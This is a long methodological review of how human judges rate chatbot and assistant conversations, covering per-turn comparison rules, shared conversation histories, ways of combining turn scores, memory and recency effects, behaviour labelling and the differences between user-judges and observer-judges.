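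Liu and colleagues compared two rules for judging at every turn. Under the one-best rule, workers have to pick a single reply, even if they like several or none. Under the all-acceptable rule, workers mark every reply they find appropriate. If they mark several, the program continues with one at random. If they mark none, it either continues with a random reply or asks the worker to write a better one. Workers saw one, two or four chatbots at a time and had to chat for at least ten turns. The researchers removed about a quarter of the conversations, for faults such as always picking the first reply, and kept 1,037 conversations with 10,043 turns.

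The all-acceptable rule lets workers record ties. In one pairing of two large chatbots, workers accepted both replies in 14% of turns and neither in 6%, in which case the program fell back on a random reply. The leading chatbot's replies were acceptable 57% of the time and its rival's 51%, a difference that was not significant. When workers had to pick one reply, the same chatbot won 62% to 38%, which was significant. Liu and colleagues suspect that a forced choice exaggerates small differences. A worker who finds both replies fine still has to pick one, and a slight habit or preference can decide the choice every time.

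They also calculated how many turns a study needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two chatbots. Their answers were 196 turns for the one-best rule and 667 for the all-acceptable rule. This looks like a large saving, but the two figures don't describe the same gap. The usual formula for a forced choice is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and d is the distance between the winner's share and an even 50%. With d = 0.10 it gives 196. But if one chatbot wins 60% of forced choices, the other wins 40%, and the gap is 20 points. A 10-point gap means 55% against 45%, so d is 0.05 and the study needs 784 turns, rather more than the 667 for the all-acceptable rule.

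The one-best rule may still have an advantage, because it seems to produce wider gaps between chatbots. Across three pairs, the winner led by 22 to 24 points when workers had to choose one response and by 6 to 12 when they marked every acceptable one. But the one-best results come from only 20 or 21 conversations per pair, compared with about 70 for each test of the all-acceptable rule.

Showing all four chatbots at once needed 430 turns under the one-best rule and 445 under the all-acceptable rule. Under the all-acceptable rule, one run tests every pair, which would otherwise take six separate studies. Showing one chatbot at a time worked worst. Workers accepted between 83% and 94% of the replies, and the small model ranked first, though it had clearly lost to its larger version in direct comparisons. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell whether a high acceptance rate came from a good chatbot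 or from a worker who accepted everything.

Workers were also more likely to accept or choose the first of two replies (55% of the time) than the second (49%). Since the order was random, this shouldn't favour either chatbot in the long run, but it adds noise that makes a real difference harder to see.

### Are ten turns ten observations?

All these sample sizes rely on each turn being an independent observation. Turns within a conversation share a user, a topic and a history, so they may not be independent. Liu and colleagues tested this by looking at whether a chatbot that won one turn tended to win the next. They found no consistent widening of the gaps between chatbots and concluded that turns are independent enough.

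That check could miss a relationship between turns rated by the same worker. Suppose half the workers like chatbot A's style and pick it 70% of the time, while the other half pick it 30% of the time. Each chatbot wins 50% of turns overall, and after winning a turn, either chatbot wins the next one 58% of the time. The gap between them is still zero, so the check finds nothing. Liu and colleagues saw a hint of this problem in their data, where ties seemed to cluster in certain workers' conversations.

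The figures from Smith and colleagues allow a rough test of whether turns within a conversation are independent. If they were, a chatbot that wins 67% of turns should win the majority of five turns in about 80% of conversations. On preference, BlenderBot 3B won 74% of conversations in the length comparison. This calculation overestimates the actual win rate by two to seven percentage points in seven of the nine combinations of rival and question. Each gap alone could be chance, since the average test had fewer than 40 conversations, but together they suggest that the turns are somewhat related.

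To estimate how many independent turns a sample is equivalent to, statisticians divide the number of turns by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of turns per conversation and ρ is the correlation between two turns of the same conversation. Liu and colleagues' first one-best comparison had 199 turns from 20 conversations, or about ten turns each. If ρ is 0.1, these are equivalent to about 105 independent turns, and a 62% win rate is still significant. If ρ is 0.3, they are equivalent to about 54, and the same win rate is no longer significant. Counting conversations as well as turns would be a sensible precaution, and having many people hold one conversation each is better than having a few hold many.

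### Choosing a reply steers the conversation

When judges choose between replies at each turn, their choices also steer the conversation. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used choices at every turn to train and compare assistants at Anthropic. In one task, crowdworkers asked for help with anything they liked, saw two replies and continued with the more helpful one. In another, they tried to provoke harmful replies and continued with the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues note that the helpful conversations therefore improve as they go on, while the hostile ones get worse. They came to think this difference made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and recommend letting users choose the better reply in both tasks.

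They convert the share of turns that each assistant wins into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of contests. The scores therefore measure how often an assistant writes the better next reply in a conversation that both assistants have helped to write, which differs from the conversations of people who use only one assistant.

Suppose assistant A offers Maya the almond tart, assistant B offers the lemon posset, and Maya picks the posset. A loses only that turn, because the tart disappears from the history and A's next reply builds on the posset. If A had been talking to Maya alone, it would have annoyed her and spent its next turn apologising. Choosing between replies at every turn therefore hides part of a mistake's effect on the rest of the conversation, as a fixed context does.

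The alternative is for each system to keep its own replies as its history while the user types one message to all of them. This can favour whichever system the user picked first. *FFAEVAL* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with three chatbots that are asked "Who is your favourite singer?" One prefers Japanese pop singers, one names Michael Jackson and one has no favourite. The user picks the Michael Jackson reply and asks why the chatbot loves him. This question doesn't fit the other two chatbots' answers, so they are likely to reply badly and lose again. Ma and colleagues call this "cascading bias".

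### One history for every chatbot

Ma and colleagues propose FFAEval, in which a user talks to several chatbots at once without knowing which is which and picks the best reply at each turn. Only that reply enters the conversation history, which all the chatbots share for the next turn. A chatbot gets a point for each turn it wins, and the user can stop at any time.

The points rank the chatbots within that conversation, and a program feeds the ranking into TrueSkill, a rating system for games with many players. TrueSkill estimates each chatbot's skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. The published score is μ − 3σ, a cautious estimate that rises as σ shrinks. Each chatbot begins with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, so its score starts at zero.

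Ma and colleagues had 20 students use FFAEval on five English and five Chinese chatbots. For comparison, people talked to each chatbot separately, and three other annotators rated each conversation. FFAEval ranked the five chatbots in the same order as these ratings in both languages, and its scores had a correlation with them of 0.977 in English and 0.986 in Chinese. Ranking single replies to a fixed context gave correlations of only 0.842 and 0.771. FFAEval also took less time, about 250 minutes to judge 2,000 English replies compared with 530 for the conversation ratings.

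A repeat of the Chinese study tested the effect of sharing the history by giving each chatbot a separate one. The correlation fell to 0.878 and Kendall's tau fell from 1 to 0.6, meaning two of the ten pairs of chatbots switched order. This is decent evidence that sharing the history helps, though it comes from five chatbots and one repetition.

They also found that, with separate histories, the chatbot that won the first turn was significantly more likely to win later ones (p = 0.0016). This is weaker evidence of cascading bias than it looks, because the best chatbot will tend to win both the first turn and later ones whatever the histories contain. The result would suggest that the histories matter only if the same test on shared-history conversations showed a smaller effect.

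Ma and colleagues and Liu and colleagues give different advice about ties. When Ma and colleagues let users pick several replies, the English correlation fell from 0.977 to 0.946 because users gave points to nearly every chatbot. Liu and colleagues prefer the all-acceptable rule for four chatbots because it allows a separate statistical test of every pair. Which advice to follow probably depends on whether the researcher wants a ranking or wants to know which differences are real.

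### Continuing a conversation that another system wrote

A shared history gives every chatbot the same text, but usually only one of them wrote the last reply. The others have to continue from wording they would not have produced.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how a recent language model's score changes when a different model wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. For every pairing of nine models, they had one model write every turn except the last and the other write the last turn. They then compared the second model's score with the score it got after writing the whole conversation itself, using automatic scoring. On a test in which each of three turns adds instructions that a program can check, the change ranged from a loss of nearly 8 percentage points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took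 over from GPT-5-nano, to a gain of about 13, when GPT-5-nano, a small model, took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 72 pairings of different models, 18 showed a statistically significant change, where chance alone would produce three or four.

The effect also differed between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better after each of the other eight models than after itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse after each of the other eight, though no single drop was large enough to rule out chance. In a contest where models share a conversation history, a weak model may therefore improve by imitating a strong one, which would make the gap between them look smaller than it would to people using each model separately. No person chose any replies in this experiment, so the size of the effect in a test like FFAEval is unknown.

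Errors can also pass from one system to another. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real conversation in which a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and later asked the model to "use t-SNE instead", a different method. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed its earlier reply, it wrote correct code. If a competitor had written that earlier reply in a shared-history test, the model would have lost a turn partly because of the competitor's code.

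The choice of history should make little difference to messages that can be answered without looking at anything earlier. Huang and colleagues used a language model to sort the later messages in real conversations, and 36.4% fell into this group.

A further experiment by Li, Li and colleagues suggests that only some replies matter. They took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task in a single message. This time they blanked out the model's earlier replies one at a time rather than all together, and had the model rewrite every reply that followed. In 63.7% of the conversations, blanking out at least one of the replies improved the final answer, but most replies made no difference when blanked out. The share would probably be lower in ordinary conversations, since these had already gone wrong. Even so, a judge who picks between two replies at a critical turn can unknowingly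 settle the outcome for both systems.

### Choosing once, then talking to each system separately

In PRISM, a large collection of people's ratings of language models from 2023, participants wrote an opening message and rated replies from up to four models. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and participants rated two of its replies at each later turn. A model that opened badly could not recover in that conversation, and the later ratings cover only models that had rated highest on the opening message.

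In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), 530 of the same people judged models after the first reply and again at the end of the conversation. Each participant wrote one opening message, saw replies from four unnamed models and chose a favourite. All four replies answered the same message, so this choice was a fair comparison of single responses. The participant then continued all four conversations in separate panels for at least two minutes, sending each model its own messages, so each model's later replies also depended on what it had said earlier. At the end, the participant ranked the four conversations and scored each from 0 to 100.

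This avoids both the shared history and the lock-in but gives up some control. Participants decided which model to talk to first and how many messages to send it, so a model they found dull at the start might get two messages and another model six. The final ranking then compares conversations of different lengths, and the person ranking them also determined those lengths.

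## From turn scores to a score for the conversation

In PRISM-X, participants scored each finished conversation themselves. Other tests collect only turn-level ratings, so the researcher has to estimate the quality of the conversation from them, most simply by taking the average. Subasic and colleagues, for example, average the ratings of single lines and don't ask anyone to rate a whole conversation. This assumes that a conversation is as good as its average reply, which may not be true. Li, Shen and colleagues list judging the overall quality of a long exchange among the field's open problems.

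### One bad reply in ten

Suppose Maya plans a dinner with each of two assistants, and an observer scores all ten replies in each conversation from 1 to 5. Both conversations total 46 points. The first assistant gets 5 for six replies and 4 for the other four, which ramble a little. The second gets 5 for its first nine replies and 1 for the last, which puts almonds on the shopping list for a guest who can't eat nuts.

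The table compares four ways of combining the scores into one number. The late-weighted mean counts the first reply's score once, the second's twice and so on up to ten times for the last, then divides the total by 55. The right-hand column shows a third conversation, in which the almonds appear in the first reply and the other nine replies get 5.

| Rule | Good throughout | Almonds in the last reply | Almonds in the first reply |
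|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Replies scored 2 or less | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Late-weighted mean | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

On a five-point scale, one reply, however dangerous, can lower the mean score of a ten-reply conversation by at most 0.4. Four slightly wordy replies that each lose one point lower it by the same amount.

Counting failures catches bad replies but ignores differences in quality above the failure threshold, so an assistant that always gets 3 looks as good as one that always gets 5. Longer conversations also give an assistant more chances to fail, so researchers usually need the share of bad replies rather than the number.

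The lowest score depends on a single judgment, and judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly scores 2% of good replies as 1, about 18% of flawless ten-reply conversations will have a lowest score of 1. With thirty replies, the figure is about 45%.

The late-weighted mean ranks the assistant that began with almonds above the one that never made a serious mistake. That ranking might be right if Maya spotted the almonds at once and forgot about them, but not if she had already bought them.

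Some benchmarks combine rules. *AnthroDial* (2026), which measures how humanlike language models are in social conversation, bases half of its score on an average over the model's replies and half on a checklist for the whole conversation. It also reports a separate, stricter score that counts a case as a pass only if the model meets every item on every reply and on the conversation as a whole. Like the lowest-score rule, this makes longer conversations harder to pass.

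Averaging turn scores can also hide a trend. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), people rated replies turn by turn on six qualities. On five of them, including overall quality, the average ratings for a language model and for human writers did not differ significantly. But ratings of the writers' replies rose slightly as the conversations went on, while ratings of the model's replies fell. In a longer conversation, the model would presumably have been rated lower than the writers.

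### What people remember of a sequence

Research in psychology suggests that people give some parts of an experience more weight than others when they judge the whole. In a 1946 experiment, Solomon Asch read people a list of someone's traits. Those who heard "intelligent" first and "envious" last formed a better impression than those who heard the same list in reverse. Psychologists call this stronger influence of early information the *primacy effect*. When the latest information has the most influence, they call it the *recency effect*.

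Smith and colleagues note that the recency effect is stronger when people judge immediately, while the latest information is still fresh. Live tests usually ask for a rating as soon as the conversation ends, so their ratings will probably show this effect.

According to the *peak-end rule*, which comes from work by Daniel Kahneman and others, people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, and hardly by its length. In one trial of an experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for half a minute more while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain in total.

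A crude version of the rule for Maya's conversations averages the scores of the worst reply and the last one. The assistant that was good throughout gets 4.5, the one whose almond reply came first gets 3, and the one whose almond reply came last gets 1.

If endings count for more, a developer can raise ratings by improving only the ending. The *Tartan* (2018) team tried this with its Alexa Prize chatbot. They suspected that users' opinions were "mercurial and ephemeral", so they wrote a goodbye script in which the bot checked that the user wanted to stop and then said something pleasant. A friendly goodbye doesn't improve any earlier reply, so if it raises the rating, the rating becomes a worse measure of the conversation.

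### Do later replies count for more?

Smith and colleagues could check for order effects in their own data, because the workers who talked to a single chatbot had given ticks to each of its six replies as well as a score at the end. The researchers fitted a linear regression, which amounts to

final score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆x₆

where x₁ to x₆ are the average ticks for each reply over the three questions (preference, humanness and interest), and the final score is also an average over the three. A larger coefficient b means that ticks for that reply go with a bigger difference in the final score, when the ticks for the other replies stay the same. The coefficients were generally higher for later replies, which Smith and colleagues see as a possible recency bias.

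The main weakness is that the same worker gave both scores, in the same window and within minutes of each other. Smith and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this may have made the two scores more alike. A worker who likes chatbots will tick more replies and give a higher final score, whichever chatbot they talk to. This makes turn-level ratings look like better predictors of the conversation score than they are, though it doesn't explain why ratings of later replies predict that score better than ratings of earlier ones.

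A passing mood could explain that. If a worker gets an annoying phone call during the fifth message, they may tick less for the last two replies and give a lower final score, even though those replies didn't affect the final score.

Later ticks may also include a judgment of the whole conversation. Someone fed up with repetition by the fifth reply may refuse to tick a sixth that would seem fine on its own. The first replies were also mostly greetings, which tell the worker little about a chatbot. To separate these explanations, a researcher could place the same bad reply at different points in otherwise similar conversations. Smith and colleagues only analysed the conversations as they happened, with about 70 for each chatbot, so their result is only weak evidence of a recency effect.

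Smith and colleagues found that a suitably weighted average of the ticks and the final score could tell two chatbots apart a little sooner than the final score alone, and much sooner than the ticks alone.

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, studied a larger set of about 2,100 conversations between crowdworkers and an AI assistant. Each worker rated their own conversation once, at the end, on a five-point scale, and nobody rated individual turns. Instead, the researchers used a program to turn each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distances between these lists.

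Satisfaction was highest when the first reply was far in meaning from the user's opening message but the conversation then moved in small steps. It was lowest when the first reply was close and the conversation then jumped about. Gooding and Grefenstette interpret this as users rewarding conversations that improve after a poor start and resenting those that get worse after a good one. If so, the third conversation in the table should score well and the second badly, and the late-weighted mean also ranks them in that order. But distance in meaning is a rough measure of quality. A good first reply can be an unexpected question, and a conversation may jump about because the user changed the subject.

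They also found signs of a peak effect in casual conversations, where one very relevant reply seemed to raise satisfaction even if the other replies wandered off topic.

Each extra turn was also associated with a rating about 0.08 lower overall and 0.11 lower in troubleshooting, but there was no significant linear effect in brainstorming. In the DSTC9 chatbot competition, by contrast, systems with longer conversations got higher scores. People chatting for fun leave when they are bored, while people troubleshooting leave when the problem is fixed. A mean of turn scores ignores length in both cases.

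Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, cite this work as evidence that early turns shape a user's impression most, although the pattern that satisfied users most included a poor start. Their benchmark uses a language model to score every reply and reports a plain average and a weighted one. The weighted average gives the first two turns a fixed weight each and divides the rest equally among the others. In the main results, this fixed weight is 0.10 and a full conversation has ten turns, so every turn gets 0.10 and the two averages are the same. They differ only when a conversation ends early, and then the first two turns count for less than the others. Gong and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 0.05 and 0.15, and the ranking of the models was stable. The weights may therefore matter little when comparing systems over many conversations, even if they change the score of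 a single conversation.

### Behaviour labels, and scores from two different people

Finch and colleagues avoided the one-worker problem in the main part of their chatbot study, after dropping DukeNet and CEM in the pilot. They had 46 undergraduates hold 400 conversations with the four remaining bots. Each conversation lasted about 30 turns, 15 of them the bot's. The students rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as relevance, consistency and overall quality. After every two conversations, they also said which was better on each quality.

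Then 125 paid evaluators, who had taken no part in the conversations, rated them in four ways:

- For *dialogue Likert*, they gave the whole conversation a score from 1 to 5 on each of the eight qualities.
- For *turn Likert*, they gave every reply a score from 1 to 5 on each quality, and the researchers took the average.
- For *comparison*, they read two conversations side by side and picked the better one on each quality, or neither.
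- For *ABC-Eval*, the researchers' own method, they answered yes or no to 16 questions about every reply.

The ABC-Eval questions are about behaviour, such as whether a reply contradicts something the bot said earlier, ignores what the user just said, gets a fact wrong, or shows an understanding of the user's feelings. A conversation's score on each question is the share of the bot's replies that show the behaviour. Finch and colleagues expected people to agree more readily about whether a reply contradicts an earlier one than about whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 for consistency.

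Before using the behaviour labels, evaluators practised on three made-up conversations and saw an explanation wherever their answers differed from the researchers'. They could continue only if they made at most one or two mistakes on the third, depending on the task.

A second evaluator rated 100 of the conversations so the researchers could measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Evaluators agreed more on most behaviour labels than on most Likert ratings or comparisons. Agreement was similar for dialogue Likert, turn Likert and comparison, except that evaluators agreed more about which of two conversations was better overall than about how good a single conversation was. Some of the advantage of the behaviour labels probably comes from the practice sessions, which taught evaluators one agreed set of answers. For rare behaviours, such as insulting the user, the agreement estimates were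 very uncertain because there were few cases.

To test sensitivity, the researchers counted how many of the six pairs of bots each question could distinguish at the 5% significance level, using 32 conversations per bot, or 32 pairs of conversations for comparisons. The table gives the average count across each method's questions and the median time an evaluator spent on one conversation.

| Method | Pairs separated, out of 6 | Minutes per conversation |
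|---|---|---|
| Behaviour labels | 3.3 | 15.2 |
| Turn Likert | 3.3 | 19.9 |
| Dialogue Likert | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Comparison | 0.8 | 4.4 |

(The 15.2 minutes cover only the labels that Finch and colleagues kept in the end, while the 3.3 covers all 16.)

Behaviour labels took less time than turn-level Likert ratings but, on average, separated no more pairs of bots. They did better on particular faults. The label for self-contradiction separated five of the six pairs, while ratings of consistency separated two with either Likert method. The label for wrong facts separated all six.

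Ratings of overall quality also separated four pairs when evaluators rated each reply, but only one when they rated the whole conversation. This doesn't make the average turn score the more valid measure, because each conversation gives about 15 turn scores and only one dialogue score. The tests also appear to treat replies from the same conversation as independent, which they may not be.

Dialogue Likert ratings also take less time than behaviour labels. In the time it takes to label 32 conversations for behaviour, evaluators could give dialogue Likert ratings to about 174. If the ratings varied by a similar amount, evaluators could then detect differences less than half as large as with 32. Someone would have to hold the extra conversations, though, so this saves time only if people are already talking to the system. Finch and colleagues think dialogue Likert may be the most cost-effective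 way to measure overall quality, and recommend adding behaviour labels to find out what a chatbot does wrong.

They next tested how well each rating predicted the overall quality of a conversation. The ratings came from the paid evaluators, and the overall scores came from the students who had held the conversations. If the same people had supplied both, generous ones would have scored high on both and harsh ones low on both, creating a correlation even if all the bots were identical. Using different people prevented this.

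The students' scores partly reflect their tastes and moods, which an outside reader can't know, so the results probably understate how well the labels capture the quality of a conversation.

Behaviour labels predicted the students' scores better overall than Likert ratings, and comparisons predicted them worst. The best predictors concerned emotional understanding, relevance, consistency and common-sense errors. Whether a bot showed knowledge mattered little. When Finch and colleagues put all of a method's ratings into one regression, many of the behaviour labels and turn Likert ratings each added information the others did not. The dialogue Likert ratings overlapped much more, perhaps because evaluators who like a conversation tend to rate it highly on everything.

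The study also shows why the lowest-score rule wouldn't work for these bots. They made common-sense errors in about 15% to 20% of their replies. If such errors occur at random, more than 90% of 15-reply conversations contain at least one, so nearly every conversation would fail. The share of bad replies can still distinguish the bots, but it doesn't reflect the order of the replies, so the study can't show whether a late error does more harm than an early one.

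The results come from four chatbots selected in 2021. Today's language models rarely produce the nonsense that some of these labels were meant to catch, and their longer replies would take longer to label.

### A running score for the conversation so far

In the early 2010s, Alexander Schmitt, Stefan Ultes and colleagues in Ulm developed *interaction quality*, a measure for telephone systems that avoids the need to choose a rule for combining turn scores. A judge listens to a recorded call and, after each exchange, scores the whole call up to that point from 1 to 5. Every call starts at 5 because nothing has gone wrong yet. If a system that gives bus times mishears the caller's stop twice, the score might fall to 3 and climb again once the system gets the stop right. The last score is a score for the whole conversation, and the judge has decided how much each failure should count. The running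 scores shouldn't be averaged, because an early failure also lowers the scores that follow and would count several times.

*Analysis of Temporal Features for Interaction Quality Estimation* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2016) uses 200 calls to a real bus information line in Pittsburgh. Three advanced students of computer science and engineering had scored 4,885 exchanges, with a kappa of 0.54. The researchers trained a program to predict the median of the three scores for each exchange from data that the system records automatically, such as speech recognition confidence.

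With data on the current exchange alone, the program got an average of 33% right across the five scores, where guessing gets 20%. With all the data, it got 47.5%. With only the history, it got 46.6%, not significantly worse. The history matters partly because the students were told to judge the call so far, but the results do show that someone who saw only the latest exchange would miss most of what the students were responding to.

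Callers could give running scores themselves, but on a real line they would have to press a button or speak after every exchange, which would lengthen the call. In *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013), 38 users gave running scores during 128 laboratory calls, and experts scored the same calls from recordings. The two sets of scores had a kappa of 0.5 and a rank correlation of 0.66. That is close to the agreement among the students on the Pittsburgh calls, so outsiders can follow a caller's satisfaction fairly well, at least for a task as simple as finding a bus.

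### From the conversation back to the reply

A score for the whole conversation would be more useful if it also showed which replies had caused it. Ultes and colleagues describe two attempts from 2010 to do this for older systems. One estimated users' satisfaction at each exchange from the single score they gave at the end, and did hardly better than chance. The other used a seven-point scale and was right 19% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

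Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *InterMT*, had more success with language models in conversations that mix text and images. Crowdworkers rated single replies on four qualities and then whole conversations on five. Models trained to predict one kind of rating could also predict the other, and training on conversations to predict ratings of replies worked better than the reverse. The researchers suggest that preferences about a whole conversation are more stable, while those about a reply depend on the moment.

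They had far more data than the 2010 studies, with 32,459 sets of human ratings. But crowdworkers rated the replies just before the conversation was rated, so if the same people did both, the two ratings may be similar for the same reason as in the study by Smith and colleagues. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that a model could write plausible, high-scoring replies while drifting from what the user wanted and leaving out key steps.

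The benchmark by Gong and colleagues shows a similar gap without human users or judges. One language model plays a user with a goal, and at each turn the model under test guesses what the user really wants. At the end, a language model judges whether the user reached the goal. On the harder of two sets of user profiles, Seed-2.0-lite had the highest completion rate, 89%, although the models in its family guessed the underlying intention correctly in at most 15% of turns. It seems that either a model can be useful to someone without being able to name their intention, or the judge was too lenient.

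## What changes when the judge is also the user

Maya's 4 for her dinner conversation reflects the assistant, the way she asked and how easily she is pleased. One way to keep these influences apart is to write a rating as a sum:

R = μ + S + U + J + C + E

- μ is the average rating over all systems and people.
- S is the system effect, or how much better or worse than average this assistant does.
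- U is the user's effect on the conversation. People who state a request clearly tend to get better replies, and people who ask harder questions tend to get worse ones.
- J is the judge's leniency, or how far this judge scores above or below other judges of the same conversations.
- C is chance variation between conversations. The same user can have a good and a bad conversation with the same assistant, partly because a language model rarely writes the same reply twice.
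- E is error, such as a slip of the finger, or a bad mood that makes a judge score the same conversation differently on another day.

When an observer-judge scores a conversation, U comes from one person and J from another. A participant-judge supplies both.

### Two unknowns and one number

Suppose Maya and her neighbour Tom each plan a dinner with the same assistant, and each rates their own conversation 3, the overall average. Ignoring chance and error, Maya may ask well, which adds a point, but judge harshly, which takes one off, while Tom loses a point by asking vaguely and gains one by judging generously. Or both may be average users and average judges. Their ratings of their own conversations would be the same in either case, but their ratings of each other's conversations would differ.

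| Conversation | Judge | If they differ | If both are average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's | Maya | 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Tom's | Tom | 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Maya's | Tom | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 3 |
| Tom's | Maya | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | 3 |

Maya could hold and rate a hundred more conversations without settling the matter, because every rating would contain the same U + J.

C and E are just as hard to separate. If Maya gives the assistant 4 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, Tuesday's conversation may have been worse, or she may have been tired. If two observers read both transcripts and both rated Tuesday's lower, the conversation probably was worse. But a company with a million conversations, each rated once by its user, can't measure agreement between raters.

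This doesn't bias a comparison between two systems if users are assigned to them at random. Lenient people then turn up about equally often on both sides, but the study needs a larger sample. Suppose the variances of U, J, C and E are 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two assistants differ by 0.25 points. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study with separate users needs 7.84 × 2 × 1.25 / 0.25², or about 314 users for each assistant. (The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², as in the formula for forced choices.) If each person talks to both assistants, U and J cancel in the difference between that person's two ratings. The study then needs 7.84 × 2 × 0.5 / 0.25², or about 126 people in all.

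That saving depends on U and J being the same for both assistants, and they may not be. A user who gives very precise instructions may help a weak assistant more than a strong one. A user who likes jokes will be lenient only towards the assistant that makes them.

### What only the user knows

People in a conversation keep checking that they have understood each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, give the example of Alan, who asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara doesn't catch it and asks, "have a car?" Alan confirms, and then she says no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan hasn't really asked his question until both of them believe that Barbara has understood it well enough.

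An outsider can't check their understanding with the speaker. In experiments that Michael Schober and Herbert Clark published in 1989, one person described abstract figures so that a partner could pick out the right ones. Overhearers who tried to do the same from the same descriptions did worse than the partners, although well above chance. Those who listened from the beginning did better than those who joined in the third round. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe how a partner, unlike an overhearer, can offer another wording and ask whether that is what the speaker meant. The speaker moves on once the partner has understood, whether or not the overhearer has.

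*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) applies this research to conversational AI. It distinguishes bystanders, whom the speakers know about, from eavesdroppers, who listen secretly or later. Speakers can adjust what they say for a bystander but not for an eavesdropper, who can only guess at what they mean. An observer-judge who reads a chat log is an eavesdropper. If Maya is discussing desserts with a chatbot and types "no, more like the other one", she knows which dessert she means, but a reader may not.

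The findings come from conversations between people and apply only in part to chatbots. Like the reader, a chatbot knows nothing about Maya beyond the transcript, unless it stores information from earlier chats. Suppose her oven is broken, and she asks for "an easy dessert" without mentioning the oven. The chatbot suggests a simple baked tart. A reader gives the reply 5 because it sensibly answers what she wrote, and Maya gives it 2 because she can't bake it. Her rating better reflects whether she got what she needed. The reader's is arguably fairer to the chatbot, though a very good chatbot might have asked about her kitchen.

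Outsiders may also remember less of a conversation than its participants. *Remembering conversation in group settings* reports an experiment in which 60 people recalled 60 human conversations after a short delay. Overhearers recalled significantly less than speakers and addressees, and more often credited a remark to the wrong person. This matters for judges who listen live, like the three at the Alexa Prize final. A judge with a transcript can reread it and may therefore have an advantage over a user who rates from memory.

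### Every user sets a different test

Each user in a live test makes up their own questions, so an assistant's score depends partly on how hard those questions were.

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, let crowdworkers talk to chatbots about any topic they liked. Two workers who talked to the same set of chatbots chose the same topic for the same chatbot in only 5% of conversations. Ji and colleagues therefore regard some of the disagreement between workers as legitimate. A chatbot may be good on dogs and poor on football, so two workers who chose those topics would rate it differently and both be right.

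Assigning a topic reduces the variation between conversations but doesn't remove it. *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov and Miller, 2018) points out that a live conversation almost always departs from earlier ones, even when the speakers have the same character descriptions.

The instructions also affect the test. Smith and colleagues note that asking workers to get to know their partner produces a different conversation from asking them to discuss a subject knowledgeably. Asking them to provoke the chatbot changes the conversation a great deal even when the topic is the same, and a short conversation can't test a chatbot's long-term memory. U can therefore differ between two studies that recruit the same kind of people, so it is risky to compare different chatbots' scores across studies.

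### Talking and judging at once

Smith and colleagues asked workers to choose between two replies at each turn and type a reason before the conversation could continue. Over six turns, a worker wrote six short explanations, which may have taken as much typing as the conversation itself. A worker who has just written that a reply was boring may look for the same fault in the next one, or may change the subject to give the chatbot another chance. Measuring this effect would require a matched group of people who chat without rating.

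People also change with practice. Smith and colleagues mention that rating every turn can show workers getting better at talking to a particular bot. Kulikov and Miller let each person hold up to six conversations with each version of their chatbot, so a person's U may have been higher in the last conversation than in the first.

A participant-judge has to think of something to say while judging, whereas an observer only has to read. Maya missed the almonds on her shopping list because she was wondering whether she had enough butter. In one transcript that Kulikov and Miller published, the chatbot answers a remark about dogs and hiking with "I love hiking, I love hiking, I love hiking." The person carries on cheerfully about driving to the trails in a Porsche and gives the conversation 3 out of 4. They may have been busy thinking of their next line, or they may have noticed the repetition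 and not minded, and we can't tell which from the rating.

But participants are not always less observant than readers. In the comparison by Smith and colleagues, participants marked the untuned chatbot down more than readers did. Participants may notice the faults that get in the way of their next message and miss the others. That would fit both cases, but it is a guess based on one transcript and one pair of chatbots.

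### Politeness, effort and the top of the scale

In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) studied 3,608 conversations between Alexa customers and Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize. The customers had rated their own conversations from 1 to 5.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 10.7% | 11.2% | 15.7% | 18.4% | 44.0% |

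Online reviews and customer surveys often have this shape too, with many ratings at the top of the scale. Some customers probably give fives out of politeness, or because five is the easiest answer and they want to finish quickly. Liang and colleagues also used only conversations of exactly ten turns, all about films. This excludes anyone who got fed up and left after three turns, so the ratings may be higher than those of Gunrock's users overall.

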